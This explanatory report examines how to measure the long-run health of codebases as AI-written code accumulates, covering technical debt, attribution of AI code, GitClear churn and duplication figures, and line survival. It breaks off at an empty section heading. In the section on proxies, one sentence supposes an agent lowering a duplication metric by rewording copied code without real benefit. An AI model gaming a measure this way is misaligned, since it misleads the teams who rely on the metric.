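# Measuring the long-run health of codebases as AI-written code accumulates

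## What codebase health means and why damage appears late

A codebase is the source code of a piece of software, together with its tests and settings. Codebase health means how easily and safely people and their tools can understand, change and run that code over the coming years. Software engineers have studied the subject for decades, because most programs stay in use after the circumstances they were written for have changed. It has become more pressing since AI systems began to write a large share of new software. Much of the damage from bad code appears only months later, when someone else has to change it.

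### The vocabulary of a software project

A software team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that holds every version of every file. Developers save their work there as commits, which are sets of edits recorded with an author, a date and a short message. A commit may change one line or ten thousand. Because the repository keeps every commit, a researcher can find out years later which one added a given line and which one removed it. Most measures of codebase health start from this record.

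Developers on a team rarely add commits directly to the main version of the code. They open a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and colleagues read it in a step called code review. If the reviewers accept it, someone merges the changes into the main version. Software does some of the checking. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A static-analysis tool reads the code without running it and flags possible faults, such as a database query that an attacker could tamper with. Each flag is called a static-analysis warning, and some of them turn out to be harmless.

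A coding agent is an AI system that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study of the AI code editor Cursor, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) contrast agents with earlier code-completion tools, which suggest individual lines from the immediate context. An agent can work through a whole codebase, edit many files, run the tests and fix what fails, while the human mainly supervises. A developer who accepts completions one at a time has at least looked at each one, but a developer using an agent receives a finished change across many files and has to decide how closely to read it.

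### Code that works today and code that can change tomorrow

Tests and code review mostly check whether a change currently does what someone asked for. Two programs can give identical output for every input, yet one takes an afternoon to extend and the other takes a month. The difference comes from things users don't see, such as how many places in the code contain the same rule, or whether a newcomer can find where to make an edit.

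Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra future work created by code that meets today's need but is hard to build on. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with borrowing in 1992. A team that takes a shortcut ships sooner, pays interest as extra effort on each later change, and repays the principal by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Technical debt is harder to measure than a loan, though. A borrower knows the sum and the due date, but the extra work a shortcut causes depends on whether anyone ever needs to change that part of the code. Plenty of ugly code runs unchanged until its owner retires it, and so causes no extra work. Technical debt is therefore an expected amount of work, roughly the chance that a change will be needed multiplied by the extra work it will then take.

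Gregg Aldana, an executive at the software vendor Appian, argued in TechRadar's *Are we vibe coding our way to a new legacy crisis?* that AI changes the nature of this debt because engineers used to know when they were cutting corners, while developers who accept generated code often don't. Aldana has a product to sell and offers no measurement of this claim, and people took on debt without noticing it long before AI. The argument still has some merit, because an engineer who knows about a shortcut can warn the next person to work on the code, but when an agent takes the shortcut, there may be nobody on the team who ever knew about it.

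### One copied function over a year

In this invented example, a company sends out invoices for small businesses. Its repository contains an 18-line function, `parse_date`, that turns text such as "03/04/2026" into a date, assuming the American order, month first. On 12 January 2026, day 0 of the example, a developer asks a coding agent to add a way for clients to upload their invoices as a spreadsheet. The agent needs to read dates, finds `parse_date`, and copies its 18 lines into the new upload file, though calling the function would have taken one line. All tests pass, a reviewer finds nothing wrong, and the developer merges the change.

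The copy violates the programming principle "do not repeat yourself". LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) explains that every piece of knowledge should have a single authoritative representation within a system. The violation causes no problems for four months.

On day 130 the company's first British client complains that the invoice form reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. A developer changes `parse_date` to account for the client's country and adds a test for British dates. All the tests pass again, but the copy in the upload file still puts the month first, and no test covers British spreadsheets.

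On day 290, at the end of October, the British client uploads a spreadsheet for the first time. One invoice is due on 05/12, meaning 5 December. The software reads the date as 12 May, treats the invoice as more than five months overdue, and emails a payment reminder to a customer who is not late. Two days later, a developer traces the complaint to the copied lines and replaces them with a call to `parse_date`.

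The usual measures would have registered this problem on very different days.

| Measure | What it captures | First day it registers the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Wrong results on known inputs | Never, until someone writes the missing test on day 292 |
| Duplication | Blocks of code that repeat other code in the same codebase | Day 0 |
| Static-analysis warnings | Possible faults that a tool finds by reading the code | Day 0 if the tool has a rule against repeated code, otherwise never |
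| Cyclomatic complexity | Independent paths through a function, roughly its decision points plus one | Day 0, but by too little to stand out |
| Churn | Share of new lines that someone changes or deletes soon afterwards, often within two weeks | Never |
| Defect count | Faults that users or staff report | Day 290 |
| Line survival | How long a merged line stays unmodified | Day 292 |
| Difficulty of the next change | Time and errors when someone modifies the code | Day 130 if someone checks that the fix is complete, otherwise day 292 |

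Duplication is the only early and clear signal here, and it shows up only because the agent copied the lines exactly. According to LeadDev, the code-analytics company GitClear counts a block as duplicated when at least five consecutive meaningful lines repeat, so 18 identical lines would easily qualify. If the agent had written the same logic with different names and in a different order, a count of repeated lines would have stayed at zero, and the British client would have had the same trouble. Bill Harding, who runs GitClear, describes the painful stage as finding "five different implementations of the same thing that are similar yet different". An alarm on day 0 also would not have distinguished this copy from the other copies that never need a fix.

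Line survival is misleading in this case, which is worse than being late. The copied lines lasted 292 days without an edit, while the well-placed original changed on day 130, so an analyst who treated long survival as a sign of quality would have preferred the copy. Security tools would not have flagged a date format. But if the function had decided who may log in, the incomplete fix on day 130 would have left a security hole open for more than five months.

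Any one copy of a piece of code adds little work on average, which is partly why teams let copies accumulate. Suppose a copy has a one-in-four chance each year of missing a fix, and each miss leads to 16 hours of work. The copy then adds an average of four hours of work a year. Five hundred such copies add 2,000 hours a year, about the working time of one full-time developer.

Real projects show a similar delay. A study by He and colleagues compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Output jumped in the first month after adoption, but the gain disappeared after two months. The rise in warnings and complexity persisted, and the study's statistical models link it to slower work afterwards. That link is the least certain finding because it rests on modelling of observational data. The timing is easier to accept, and a team that measured only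 its output over the first six weeks would have recorded a success.

### How much code AI writes in 2026

The highest published figures for the share of code written by AI come from the companies that build the models. Anthropic reported in its filing to go public that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the company did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and the percentage depends on which definition is used. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic had earlier in the year put Claude's share of code entering its production codebase, the code behind its live products, at more than 80%, and its leaders reached 90% only by counting scripts and experimental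 code.

Code volume has grown along with the share. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the amended filing quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company had reported eight times as much for the second quarter. The jump could reflect a large rise in output over the summer, a different way of counting, or both. Even the lower figure means that each engineer is now responsible for several times as much code as two years ago.

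Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In a survey by the software company Sonar, 979 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes rightly warns against averaging such figures, because Google's covers one company's new code, while Sonar's is based on individuals' estimates and includes code that AI only assisted.

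The best estimate for ordinary professional work comes from JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). Between May and July 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they reported that agents wrote about 47% of it outright, and that they themselves wrote about 38% with some AI assistance and about 27% by hand. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. The shares also varied widely among developers. About 22% left more than four-fifths of their code to agents, while those who work mainly in C and C++, older languages common in operating systems and devices, wrote 38% by hand. These figures are self-reported and developers may misremember, but the sample is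 large and JetBrains weighted it to match the world's developers.

More than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest host of repositories, started from an agent's draft, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so it treats the figure as a minimum. The figure counts pull requests, not lines of code, and a human may rewrite a draft before merging it. About 87% of the agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others, so reviewers often have more to check.

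The AI-written share of code looks far lower in the open-source libraries that other software depends on. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) scanned 5,682 widely used repositories and found explicit signs of AI in 5.32% of commits in July 2026, up from 0.48% in August 2025. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counted agents as co-authors on 10% of pull requests to critical projects in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025. Maintainers of these projects may well be more cautious than the average employer. But both counts include only declared AI use, so part of the gap from JetBrains' 47% must come from developers who declared nothing. Agents probably wrote about half of new professional code by mid-2026 and an unknown, smaller part of the older shared code it depends on, and both shares were rising fast.

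### Three difficulties in measuring the damage

Knowing who wrote the code is harder than those percentages suggest. Any claim that AI-written code ages better or worse than human code depends on attribution, which means deciding whether an AI tool or a person wrote each piece of code. If the developer in the invented example had committed the agent's work under her own name, the repository would list the 18 copied lines as human work, and a study of AI code would attribute the October failure to human-written code. Methods for detecting AI code produce both false positives and false negatives.

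Researchers also can't observe future cost when code is merged, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The date-parsing example shows why the choice is awkward. Duplication was visible at once but didn't show whether this copy would ever matter. The defect report was unambiguous but came 290 days later. Churn was easy to compute but didn't reveal the problem at all. A proxy can also become less useful once people or models work to improve the number. For example, an agent could have lowered measured duplication by rewording the copied function, with no benefit to anyone.

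Long-run studies also take time, and the tools keep changing in the meantime. In April 2026, He and colleagues presented their findings on projects that had mostly adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The amount of new code makes this worse. According to Rojas, GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. Nearly three-quarters of the commits from those two years were therefore less than a year old when the period ended. Agents opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026 alone, and a study that follows code for a full year cannot report on any of them before September 2027.

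## Telling which code was written by AI

Git, the program that keeps the history of most repositories, stores a name and an email address with every commit. Its `git blame` command uses them to show who last changed each line. But Git has no field for the tool that produced the code, so anyone comparing AI code with human code has to rely on other traces, most of which were not created for research.

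### Traces in the project history

Some agents add a co-author line, such as "Co-authored-by: Claude", to the end of the commit message. Others commit under their own bot account. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for both in a census of 180 million repositories and checked samples by hand. All 184 bot-account commits they checked came from an agent. Matches on the text of commit messages were less reliable. In a sample from the October 2025 data, 75% were genuine, compared with 90.5% in one from April 2026.

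Searching only for bot accounts can miss most AI-written commits. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, bot accounts made only 28,154 of the 850,157 commits found by the combined methods, or 3.3%. The total is itself a minimum because it excludes commits that carry no trace of the agent.

Co-author lines can also be false. In April 2026 Microsoft changed a default setting in its code editor, VS Code, so that it credited the AI assistant GitHub Copilot as a co-author. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*, the line appeared even on commits that developers had written with AI features switched off. VS Code added the line after the developer had finished the commit message, so nobody could catch it before committing. Microsoft reversed the change, but this did not correct existing commits. 3GPP's *Revert commit message due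 to a bug in VS code* is a request to remove one such line from a project hosted by the telecoms standards body. A study that counts Copilot co-author lines from that spring will probably include some human work.

Branch names are another clue. A branch is a parallel version of the code where someone prepares a change, and several agents begin their branch names with a prefix such as `codex/` or `cursor/`. The prefix helps because many agents have no account of their own. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Cognition's autonomous agent Devin use bot accounts, but a pull request from OpenAI's Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of the developer who started the agent. The prefix shows that an agent started the work but not how much the developer then rewrote, and it is lost if someone renames the branch.

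Many teams also squash a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into a single new one. This often erases the agent's marks from the commit record. Codex opened 814,522 pull requests in the largest public collection, yet Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its signature. Claude Code had 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests. The choice of record also affects which kinds of work represent an agent in a study. New features made up 45% of the Devin pull requests that Khosravani and Mockus could classify but only 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

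### Traces in files, and code without traces

Configuration files identify projects instead of commits. Teams that use Cursor may keep a file called `.cursorrules` with instructions for the tool, and Claude Code has a similar file, `CLAUDE.md`. He et al. used `.cursorrules` to find projects that had adopted Cursor, which suits a comparison of whole projects before and after adoption. Khosravani and Mockus found the file in 28,909 projects but found no commits with a Cursor mark, so a search of commits alone would have missed the tool. However, a team can add the file and never use the tool, and the file doesn't show which lines the tool wrote. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 63.6% also had at least one commit that carried Claude's mark. The others may use Claude without leaving marks, or may have tried it once.

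Some developers label AI code themselves, with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for such comments, then used rules and a language model to discard those that mentioned AI for some other reason. This left 19,816 files. Checking by hand, they confirmed 88 of 100 positive labels from the rules and 85 of 100 from the language model. The labels are fairly accurate, but the files come only from people who disclosed using AI, and most of them had used a general chatbot instead of a coding agent.

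An inline completion, the text that an editor suggests while a developer types, usually leaves no trace because it looks like typing once accepted. Text classifiers could in principle catch it, because they need only the code. The detectors that Khosravani and Mockus review check for text that a language model can predict unusually well, uniform style and repeated sequences. But routine human code is predictable too, and a completion of one or two lines contains very little text to classify. Relying on a classifier can also make a study's reasoning circular. If the classifier treats repetition as a sign of AI, the study will find that the code it labels as AI is repetitive, whoever wrote it.

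The companies that make the tools have better data, since their own software inserts the text and can log it, including completions. OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) announced analytics dashboards for administrators whose teams use Codex. Each vendor's logs cover only its own products, and outside researchers rarely see them. Git AI's *Agent Blame*, a page from the makers of a tool that tracks AI code, criticizes vendors for counting only the lines their agents generate. Git AI had a reason to say this, since it was promoting an alternative. It is still important to distinguish generated code from committed code, because developers delete or rewrite much of what is generated before committing it.

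### The AIDev dataset and its audit

Many studies of coding agents use the same dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025, across 116,211 repositories. For a subset of 33,596, from repositories with more than 100 stars, it also includes reviews, comments and the edits themselves. Its labels come from branch prefixes, bot accounts and Claude's co-author line, so it misses agents' pull requests that have none of these traces.

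Codex opened 87% of the AI pull requests in the AIDev dataset, although OpenAI had released it only in mid-May 2025. A simple average over the dataset therefore mostly describes Codex's first eleven weeks. AIDev has far fewer human pull requests, with 6,618 from the first half of 2025.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested how reliable the agent labels are. They inspected the commits in a random sample of 325 merged agent pull requests, ignoring trivial edits such as spacing changes. A second person independently labelled 100 of the pull requests and agreed closely with the first. The agent had made every substantive change in 67.1% of the sample, a person had made every one in 6.2%, and both had made substantive changes in 21.8%. The history of the remaining 4.9% was unclear.

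An agent took part in 88.9% of cases, so these labels are good enough to show agent involvement, but they are much weaker evidence that the agent wrote a particular line. Label quality also varies by tool. Among the audited pull requests that entered the team's main study, agents had made substantive changes in 98.4% of those from Devin but only 82.8% of those from the other four agents. A comparison of Devin with Codex therefore partly reflects Devin's more accurate labels.

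The audit sampled only pull requests with an agent label, so it gives no estimate of hidden AI help in the human group, which could be a bigger problem.

### How wrong labels shrink a real difference

As an invented example, suppose that 12% of AI-written changes and 8% of human-written changes contain a defect, a true gap of 4 percentage points. A researcher sorts the changes into two groups using the traces above. The "AI" group is 90% AI-written, because people wrote some of the labelled changes. The "human" group is 40% AI-written, because many developers used a tool that left no trace.

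| Group | Calculation | Observed defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 8% | 11.6% |
| "Human" | 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 12% | 9.6% |

The researcher sees a gap of 2 points, half the real difference. Most of the reduction comes from AI-written code in the human group. Without it, the observed gap would have been 3.6 points.

In general, if *p* is the share of AI code in the "AI" group and *q* is its share in the "human" group, then

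observed gap = true gap × (*p* − *q*).

Here *p* − *q* is 0.5. If *q* rose to 0.7, the gap would shrink to 0.8 points. A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the effect, a study would need about 880 changes per group to detect the true gap and about 3,700 to detect the observed one. A study of 1,000 changes per group could easily find no significant difference even if AI code had 50% more defects.

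A researcher who knows *p* and *q* can reverse the calculation and divide 2 points by 0.5 to recover the true 4. An audit like that of Rahman and colleagues gives a rough estimate of *p*. If the mixed pull requests were half AI and the unclear ones are set aside, *p* would be about 0.82. Estimating *q* is harder because it requires finding AI use that left no trace. The correction also assumes that mislabelled code resembles other code of its kind, which may not be true. Developers might label a large feature from an agent but not a two-line completion, which has far less room for a defect.

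### The disappearing human baseline

The value of *q* is almost certainly rising. In the JetBrains survey from mid-2026, developers reported writing only about 27% of their code by hand, so a commit without AI marks is no longer good evidence that a person wrote it. The code that people still write by hand is also more often in languages such as C and C++, and perhaps more often in areas where agents do badly. As a result, even a perfectly labelled human group from 2026 would differ from the AI group in more than who wrote the code.

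One remedy is to use older code as the baseline. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so code from before 2023 contains little that was written by AI, although GitHub had been selling Copilot since June 2022. But libraries, team sizes and testing tools have also changed since then, and a simple comparison of 2022 with 2026 would mix up their effects with those of AI. Adding similar projects that didn't adopt the tool, as He and colleagues did, removes some of this error. New projects have no earlier code to use as a baseline. Khosravani and Mockus found that 19 of 28 projects using an agent called OpenHands had adopted it within 30 days of starting.

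Comparing AI and human code within the same repository means that both face the same reviewers and coding standards. Mao and colleagues matched AI files with human files in the same repository and language, and of similar length where possible. Restricting comparisons this way also makes the sample much smaller. Rahman and colleagues began with AIDev's 932,791 agent pull requests and kept 1,470, partly because only 816 repositories had both agent and human pull requests.

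Agents and people still do different tasks within a repository. In AIDev, 43.0% of agent pull requests added features, compared with 29.4% of human ones. A within-repository comparison also doesn't account for hidden AI use, and may make that problem worse, because developers in a repository that accepts agents' work probably also use AI for the changes they submit as their own. It is still the better choice for asking how agents' pull requests turn out compared with those people submit to the same repository, but it can't show what the code would have been like without AI.

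### Recording authorship during editing

The most direct remedy is to record who wrote each line as it is written. Git AI, an open-source Git extension, does this with the agents' cooperation. After an agent edits a file, the extension marks the new lines as AI-written. When the developer commits, it attaches a note to the commit listing which agent session produced which lines. It also copies this information across when developers squash or otherwise rewrite commits, which tends to erase ordinary marks. Git AI lists more than a dozen supported agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Devin. In the date-parsing example, such a note would have identified the 18 copied lines as the agent's work, whatever name was on the commit.

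The records also have gaps. Git AI still loses track of AI code when a developer moves a file with `git mv`. An older page from Git AI also warned that copying and pasting AI code drops its label, and that automatic formatting can cause AI lines to be labeled as human. These errors add AI code to the human group, which is the kind of error that caused most of the distortion in the defect example. Git AI also treats edits between agent runs as human, so it may well count a completion that a developer accepts while typing as human work.

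There is no settled common standard yet. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a shared format that labels each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can name the model and link to the conversation behind the code. The format lets each tool decide where to store the records and what to do when developers rewrite version history, so two compliant tools could keep different records of the same project. In January, Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) listed Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI and Google's agent Jules among the format's supporters. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams and rated the format "Assess" (*Agent Trace*, 2026). By late November it was still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments. Birkholz and Heldt's *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (2026) proposes a separate format that combines file attribution with a record of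 the agent's whole session.

OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026. According to the headline of Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), the aim was to help Codex "prove its ROI", or return on investment. The extension's code is open, so outsiders can check how it counts, but a company that sells a coding agent now employs the people who built one of the main tools for measuring such agents. Records of this kind also begin only when a team installs the software, so for most of the code that agents wrote in 2025 and 2026, researchers will still have to rely on co-author lines, bot accounts and branch names.

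## Churn, copied code and refactoring across whole repositories

Researchers can measure every change in a large set of repositories and watch how the mix of changes shifts as AI tools spread, which avoids having to label code as AI or human. GitClear has worked this way since 2020, and many articles about AI and code quality rely on its figures. The company sells software that measures code, so it gains when managers worry about quality they can't see, though it has also published results that favour AI.

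### How GitClear classifies a changed line

Git's standard comparison of two versions shows only added and deleted lines. If a developer moves a function to another file, Git shows one block deleted and an identical block added. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) defines the finer categories that GitClear's software uses to sort changes.

| Class | Rule |
|---|---|
| Added | A new line that isn't a small edit of an existing one |
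| Updated | An existing line with about three words or fewer changed |
| Moved | A line cut from one place and pasted unchanged into another file or function |
| Copy/pasted | Identical lines that one commit puts into several files or functions |
| Find/replaced | The same text replaced consistently in three or more places |
| Deleted | A line removed and not restored for at least two weeks |

Lines count as copy/pasted only if both copies are in the same commit. In the date-parsing example, the agent copied 18 lines from a file it did not change. The commit therefore contained only one copy, and the lines count as added. GitClear counts duplicate blocks of five or more lines separately.

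GitClear counts a line as churn if a developer pushes it to the shared repository and someone reverts or substantially rewrites it within two weeks. It divides churned lines by all changed lines, including those that developers only moved or deleted. In 2023 that was 2,952,912 out of 53,444,702, or 5.5%. Dividing by added lines alone would give 13%.

Churn also depends on when people push their work. An agent that rewrites a function six times produces a lot of churn if it pushes every attempt, but none if it pushes only the last. A line rewritten on day 15 doesn't count, which is one reason other researchers follow merged lines for as long as they last.

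### The trend from 2020 to 2026

The 2024 report covered 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. About two-thirds came from companies that had agreed to share anonymised data, and the rest from open-source projects. Over those years, moved lines fell from 25.0% to 16.9% of changes, copy/pasted lines rose from 8.3% to 10.5%, and churn rose from 3.3% to 5.5%.

Harding and Kloster also projected that churn would reach 7.1% in 2024. They asked an OpenAI model to fit a quadratic curve to two data points, 2022 and 2023. Infinitely many such curves pass through two points, and the model's answer continued the straight line between them. GitClear's slides in LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025) put churn at only 5.1% in 2025. The slides also give 3.3% for 2022, compared with 4.0% in the earlier report, so the two sets of figures don't form one continuous series.

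The next report, GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), extended the data through the end of 2024, to 211 million lines. Copy/pasted lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) reported an eightfold increase in duplicate blocks during 2024, while GitClear's page for the report advertises "4x more code cloning". The share of copy/pasted lines grew much less, from 8.3% in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024, according to the blogger Igor Maric (2026). If duplicate blocks were initially rare, they could multiply without a comparable rise in copied lines.

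GitClear's 2026 study, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev reported these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Repeated blocks of five or more meaningful lines | +81% |
| Refactoring | Moved lines | −70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Changes to code that nobody had touched for over 12 months | −74% |
| Reuse of functions | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
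| Error masking | Code that suppresses errors or unexpected inputs | +47% |

The invoice software's `parse_date` would be masking errors if it returned today's date whenever it couldn't read the text. The program would keep running, but some invoices would have the wrong date and nobody would get a warning. Counting error-handling code can't distinguish this from sensible precautions, such as retrying a failed network connection.

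LeadDev compares the duplication figure with "pre-AI times", but the data begin in 2023, when developers were already using Copilot and ChatGPT. A 2023 baseline would therefore understate any changes AI caused. Harding, the study's author, found it encouraging that "the duplication didn't increase as much and churn only somewhat". He was more surprised by how widely the pattern had spread, especially the neglect of old code. Even at a constant rate of duplication, copies accumulate every month, and they accumulate faster as the volume of code grows.

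### From trend to cause

*The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026) cites GitClear's rises in duplication and churn as evidence that AI-generated code carries hidden costs. But these figures are averages over all the code in the sample, whether people or AI wrote it, and some of the changes came too early for AI to explain. In GitClear's 2024 report, the share of moved lines had its largest annual fall in 2022, from 24.7% to 20.5%. Harding and Kloster estimated that only 5–10% of developers used Copilot that year, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November. They also reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but this rests on four yearly data points and rough guesses about how many developers used Copilot. Almost anything that began to rise in 2022 would correlate with churn about as well.

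The sample also grew from 497 repositories in 2020 to 1,294 in 2023, and the number of committers per repository fell from about 26 to 17. Smaller teams may refactor less whether or not they use AI.

GitClear's use of percentages makes some of the declines look steeper than they were. Developers in the sample moved about 9.04 million lines in both 2021 and 2023, but moved lines fell by almost a third as a share of all changes because developers made many more changes of other kinds. Per committer, moved lines fell by 19% and added lines rose by 27%, so refactoring did decline, though by less than its share did. The difference is larger for old code. Harding and Kloster wrote that developers changed code older than a month 24% less frequently in 2023 than in 2022, but this was a fall in that code's share of all revised lines. The number of such lines revised per committer stayed at about 24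 a year. Developers were doing as much work on old code as before and more on new code. The 74% drop in legacy refactoring in the 2026 study may partly be due to the same effect.

That study also found that AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of all commits. If those commits contained a quarter of the changed lines and no moved lines, and developers refactored as before in all other commits, the share of moved lines would fall by 25%, far less than the observed 70%. AI-assisted commits could explain the whole fall only if they contained at least 70% of the changed lines. Perhaps they are much larger than average, or many other AI-assisted commits were not labelled. Otherwise, developers must also have begun to refactor less in code they wrote without AI.

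The mix of project types and languages also affects these measurements. A project less than a year old has no code that has gone untouched for 12 months, so an influx of new projects automatically lowers measured legacy refactoring. The count of error masking includes safe-navigation operators, which skip a step when a value is missing. JavaScript has such an operator and Python doesn't, so a shift towards JavaScript could raise the count. The wider population of code has changed. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports 7.38 billion commits on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times the figure a year earlier. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) describes record growth across every industry and "every kind of builder". GitClear's sample consists mainly of companies and large open-source projects, and may have changed less than GitHub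 as a whole.

Engineering Enablement, a newsletter that also comes from a vendor of measurement tools, reported different aggregate results from more than 500 companies in the first two quarters of 2026. Its score for how easily developers can understand and modify their code improved by 3.8%, while their confidence that changes wouldn't break anything fell by 6.1%. Two quarters are too short to establish a trend, but the result shows that related averages can move in opposite directions.

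AI probably contributed to the rise in copying. Harding and Kloster pointed out that early assistants suggested code to add but never suggested moving or deleting any. That explanation is weaker for agents, which can also move and delete code. Studies that compare projects before and after they adopt AI tools have found only small and inconsistent effects on duplication, so GitClear's 81% is a poor estimate of AI's contribution.

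### Churn per unit of output

GitClear's *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, January 2026) came closer to a direct comparison by grouping developers by their AI use each week, as recorded by Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. The data cover 2,172 developer-weeks at commercial companies between September and December 2025. According to its summary, heavy AI users had 4 to 10 times the output of non-users and 9 times the churn.

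The headline figures don't establish whether their code was less stable than non-users' code, because the answer depends on which output figure is used. With 4 times the output, 9 times the churn is 2.25 times as much churn per unit of output. With 10 times the output, it is 0.9 times as much, slightly better than non-users.

Figures for each group narrow the range. The ninefold churn is for regular users, whose output was about 4 times that of non-users. The heaviest users, whom Harding calls power users, had about 19 times the churn of non-users. Output here means GitClear's Diff Delta, a weighted score for lasting changes to code, rather than a count of lines.

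| Weekly average | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per 100 points of Diff Delta | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |

Per unit of output, regular AI users churned about 2.3 times as much code as non-users, and power users about 1.4 times as much. Per commit, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.4. The group of power users was small.

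These ratios still compare different people. Harding suggests that heavy AI users are more often senior engineers or work at startups, where the median developer's Diff Delta is 89% higher than at large companies. GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect*, a version of the study from GitClear's partner, says the researchers inferred seniority from behaviour rather than measuring it. When Harding compared regular users with their own work a year earlier, their output had risen by about 25%, far less than the fourfold gap between groups. The ninefold gap in churn also comes from comparing groups, so it too could shrink if users were compared with their own earlier work.

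More churn isn't always bad. In 2024 Harding and Kloster described churned lines as incomplete or erroneous work, but by 2026 Harding warned against treating churn as a clear signal of bad code. GitKraken lists rapid iteration on prototypes among the causes of churn. Regular AI users committed about five times as often as non-users. If they pushed as often as they committed, more of their drafts would have reached the shared repository, where GitClear counts every rewrite.

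The same study gives little support to the claim that AI users copy more for a given amount of work. Regular users produced 4.1 times as many copy/pasted lines as non-users and 4.2 times as much output, averaged over several measures. Harding attributes this to experienced developers removing AI's repetition before it reaches production, and he predicted that duplication would rise as junior colleagues used AI more. Copying per unit of output is the fairer measure for judging a tool, but a team maintaining the code needs to know the total, since four times as much code with the same rate of copying contains four times as many copies.

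### When copied code causes trouble

A copy causes trouble when it has to change together with the original. LeadDev's 2025 article says that academic studies repeatedly link such copies to higher defect rates. GitClear's press page quotes an InfoWorld article that associates copied blocks with 15% to 50% more defects. Removing every copy might not prevent that many defects, because developers may copy more in code that is already difficult or changes often.

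Copied code does little harm when the copies have no reason to change together. If two tests each set up the same sample invoice, a developer can read either test without opening another file. Two features may also follow the same rule by coincidence. If invoices and payroll both round to the nearest cent, a shared function saves a few lines, but changing it later for payroll could break invoicing.

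Harding and Kloster didn't separate test code from other code, and acknowledged that test code probably affects the level of copying. But extra testing is unlikely to explain much of the rise in copying, because tests made up about a sixth of Diff Delta in all three groups in the 2026 cohort study.

Type-4 clones are reworded copies of code, which a count of identical lines misses. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents produce more of these clones than human developers do. This is better evidence about agents than GitClear's trend because it directly compares agents' work with people's. Reviewers didn't react against the redundancy, and were less negative about AI-generated pull requests than about human ones. A team that relies on review and a search for identical lines could therefore miss most of these copies.

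Redundant code can slow down agents as well as people. In Polyscan's *Ruff, mypy, pytest, and then what?* (2026), a developer describes asking an agent to change how a program standardised a value. Earlier sessions had left four functions that did roughly the same thing, although all the tests passed. The agent read all four, changed one, found that other parts of the program used different copies, and ended up changing three. This is a single anecdote from a company that sells a tool for detecting such duplication, but it resembles the incomplete fix to `parse_date`, with the added difficulty that neither the agent nor the developer knew which version was authoritative.

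## How long AI-written lines last after merging

GitClear stops counting churn two weeks after a line reaches the shared repository, so it would miss trouble like that in the invented example, where the copied date function first caused a problem after nine months. Several research teams have therefore followed individual lines from the day they were merged for as long as their data allowed. In 2026 they variously concluded that agents' lines last longer than human lines, about as long, or not as long. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they counted.

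### Following a line from merge to modification

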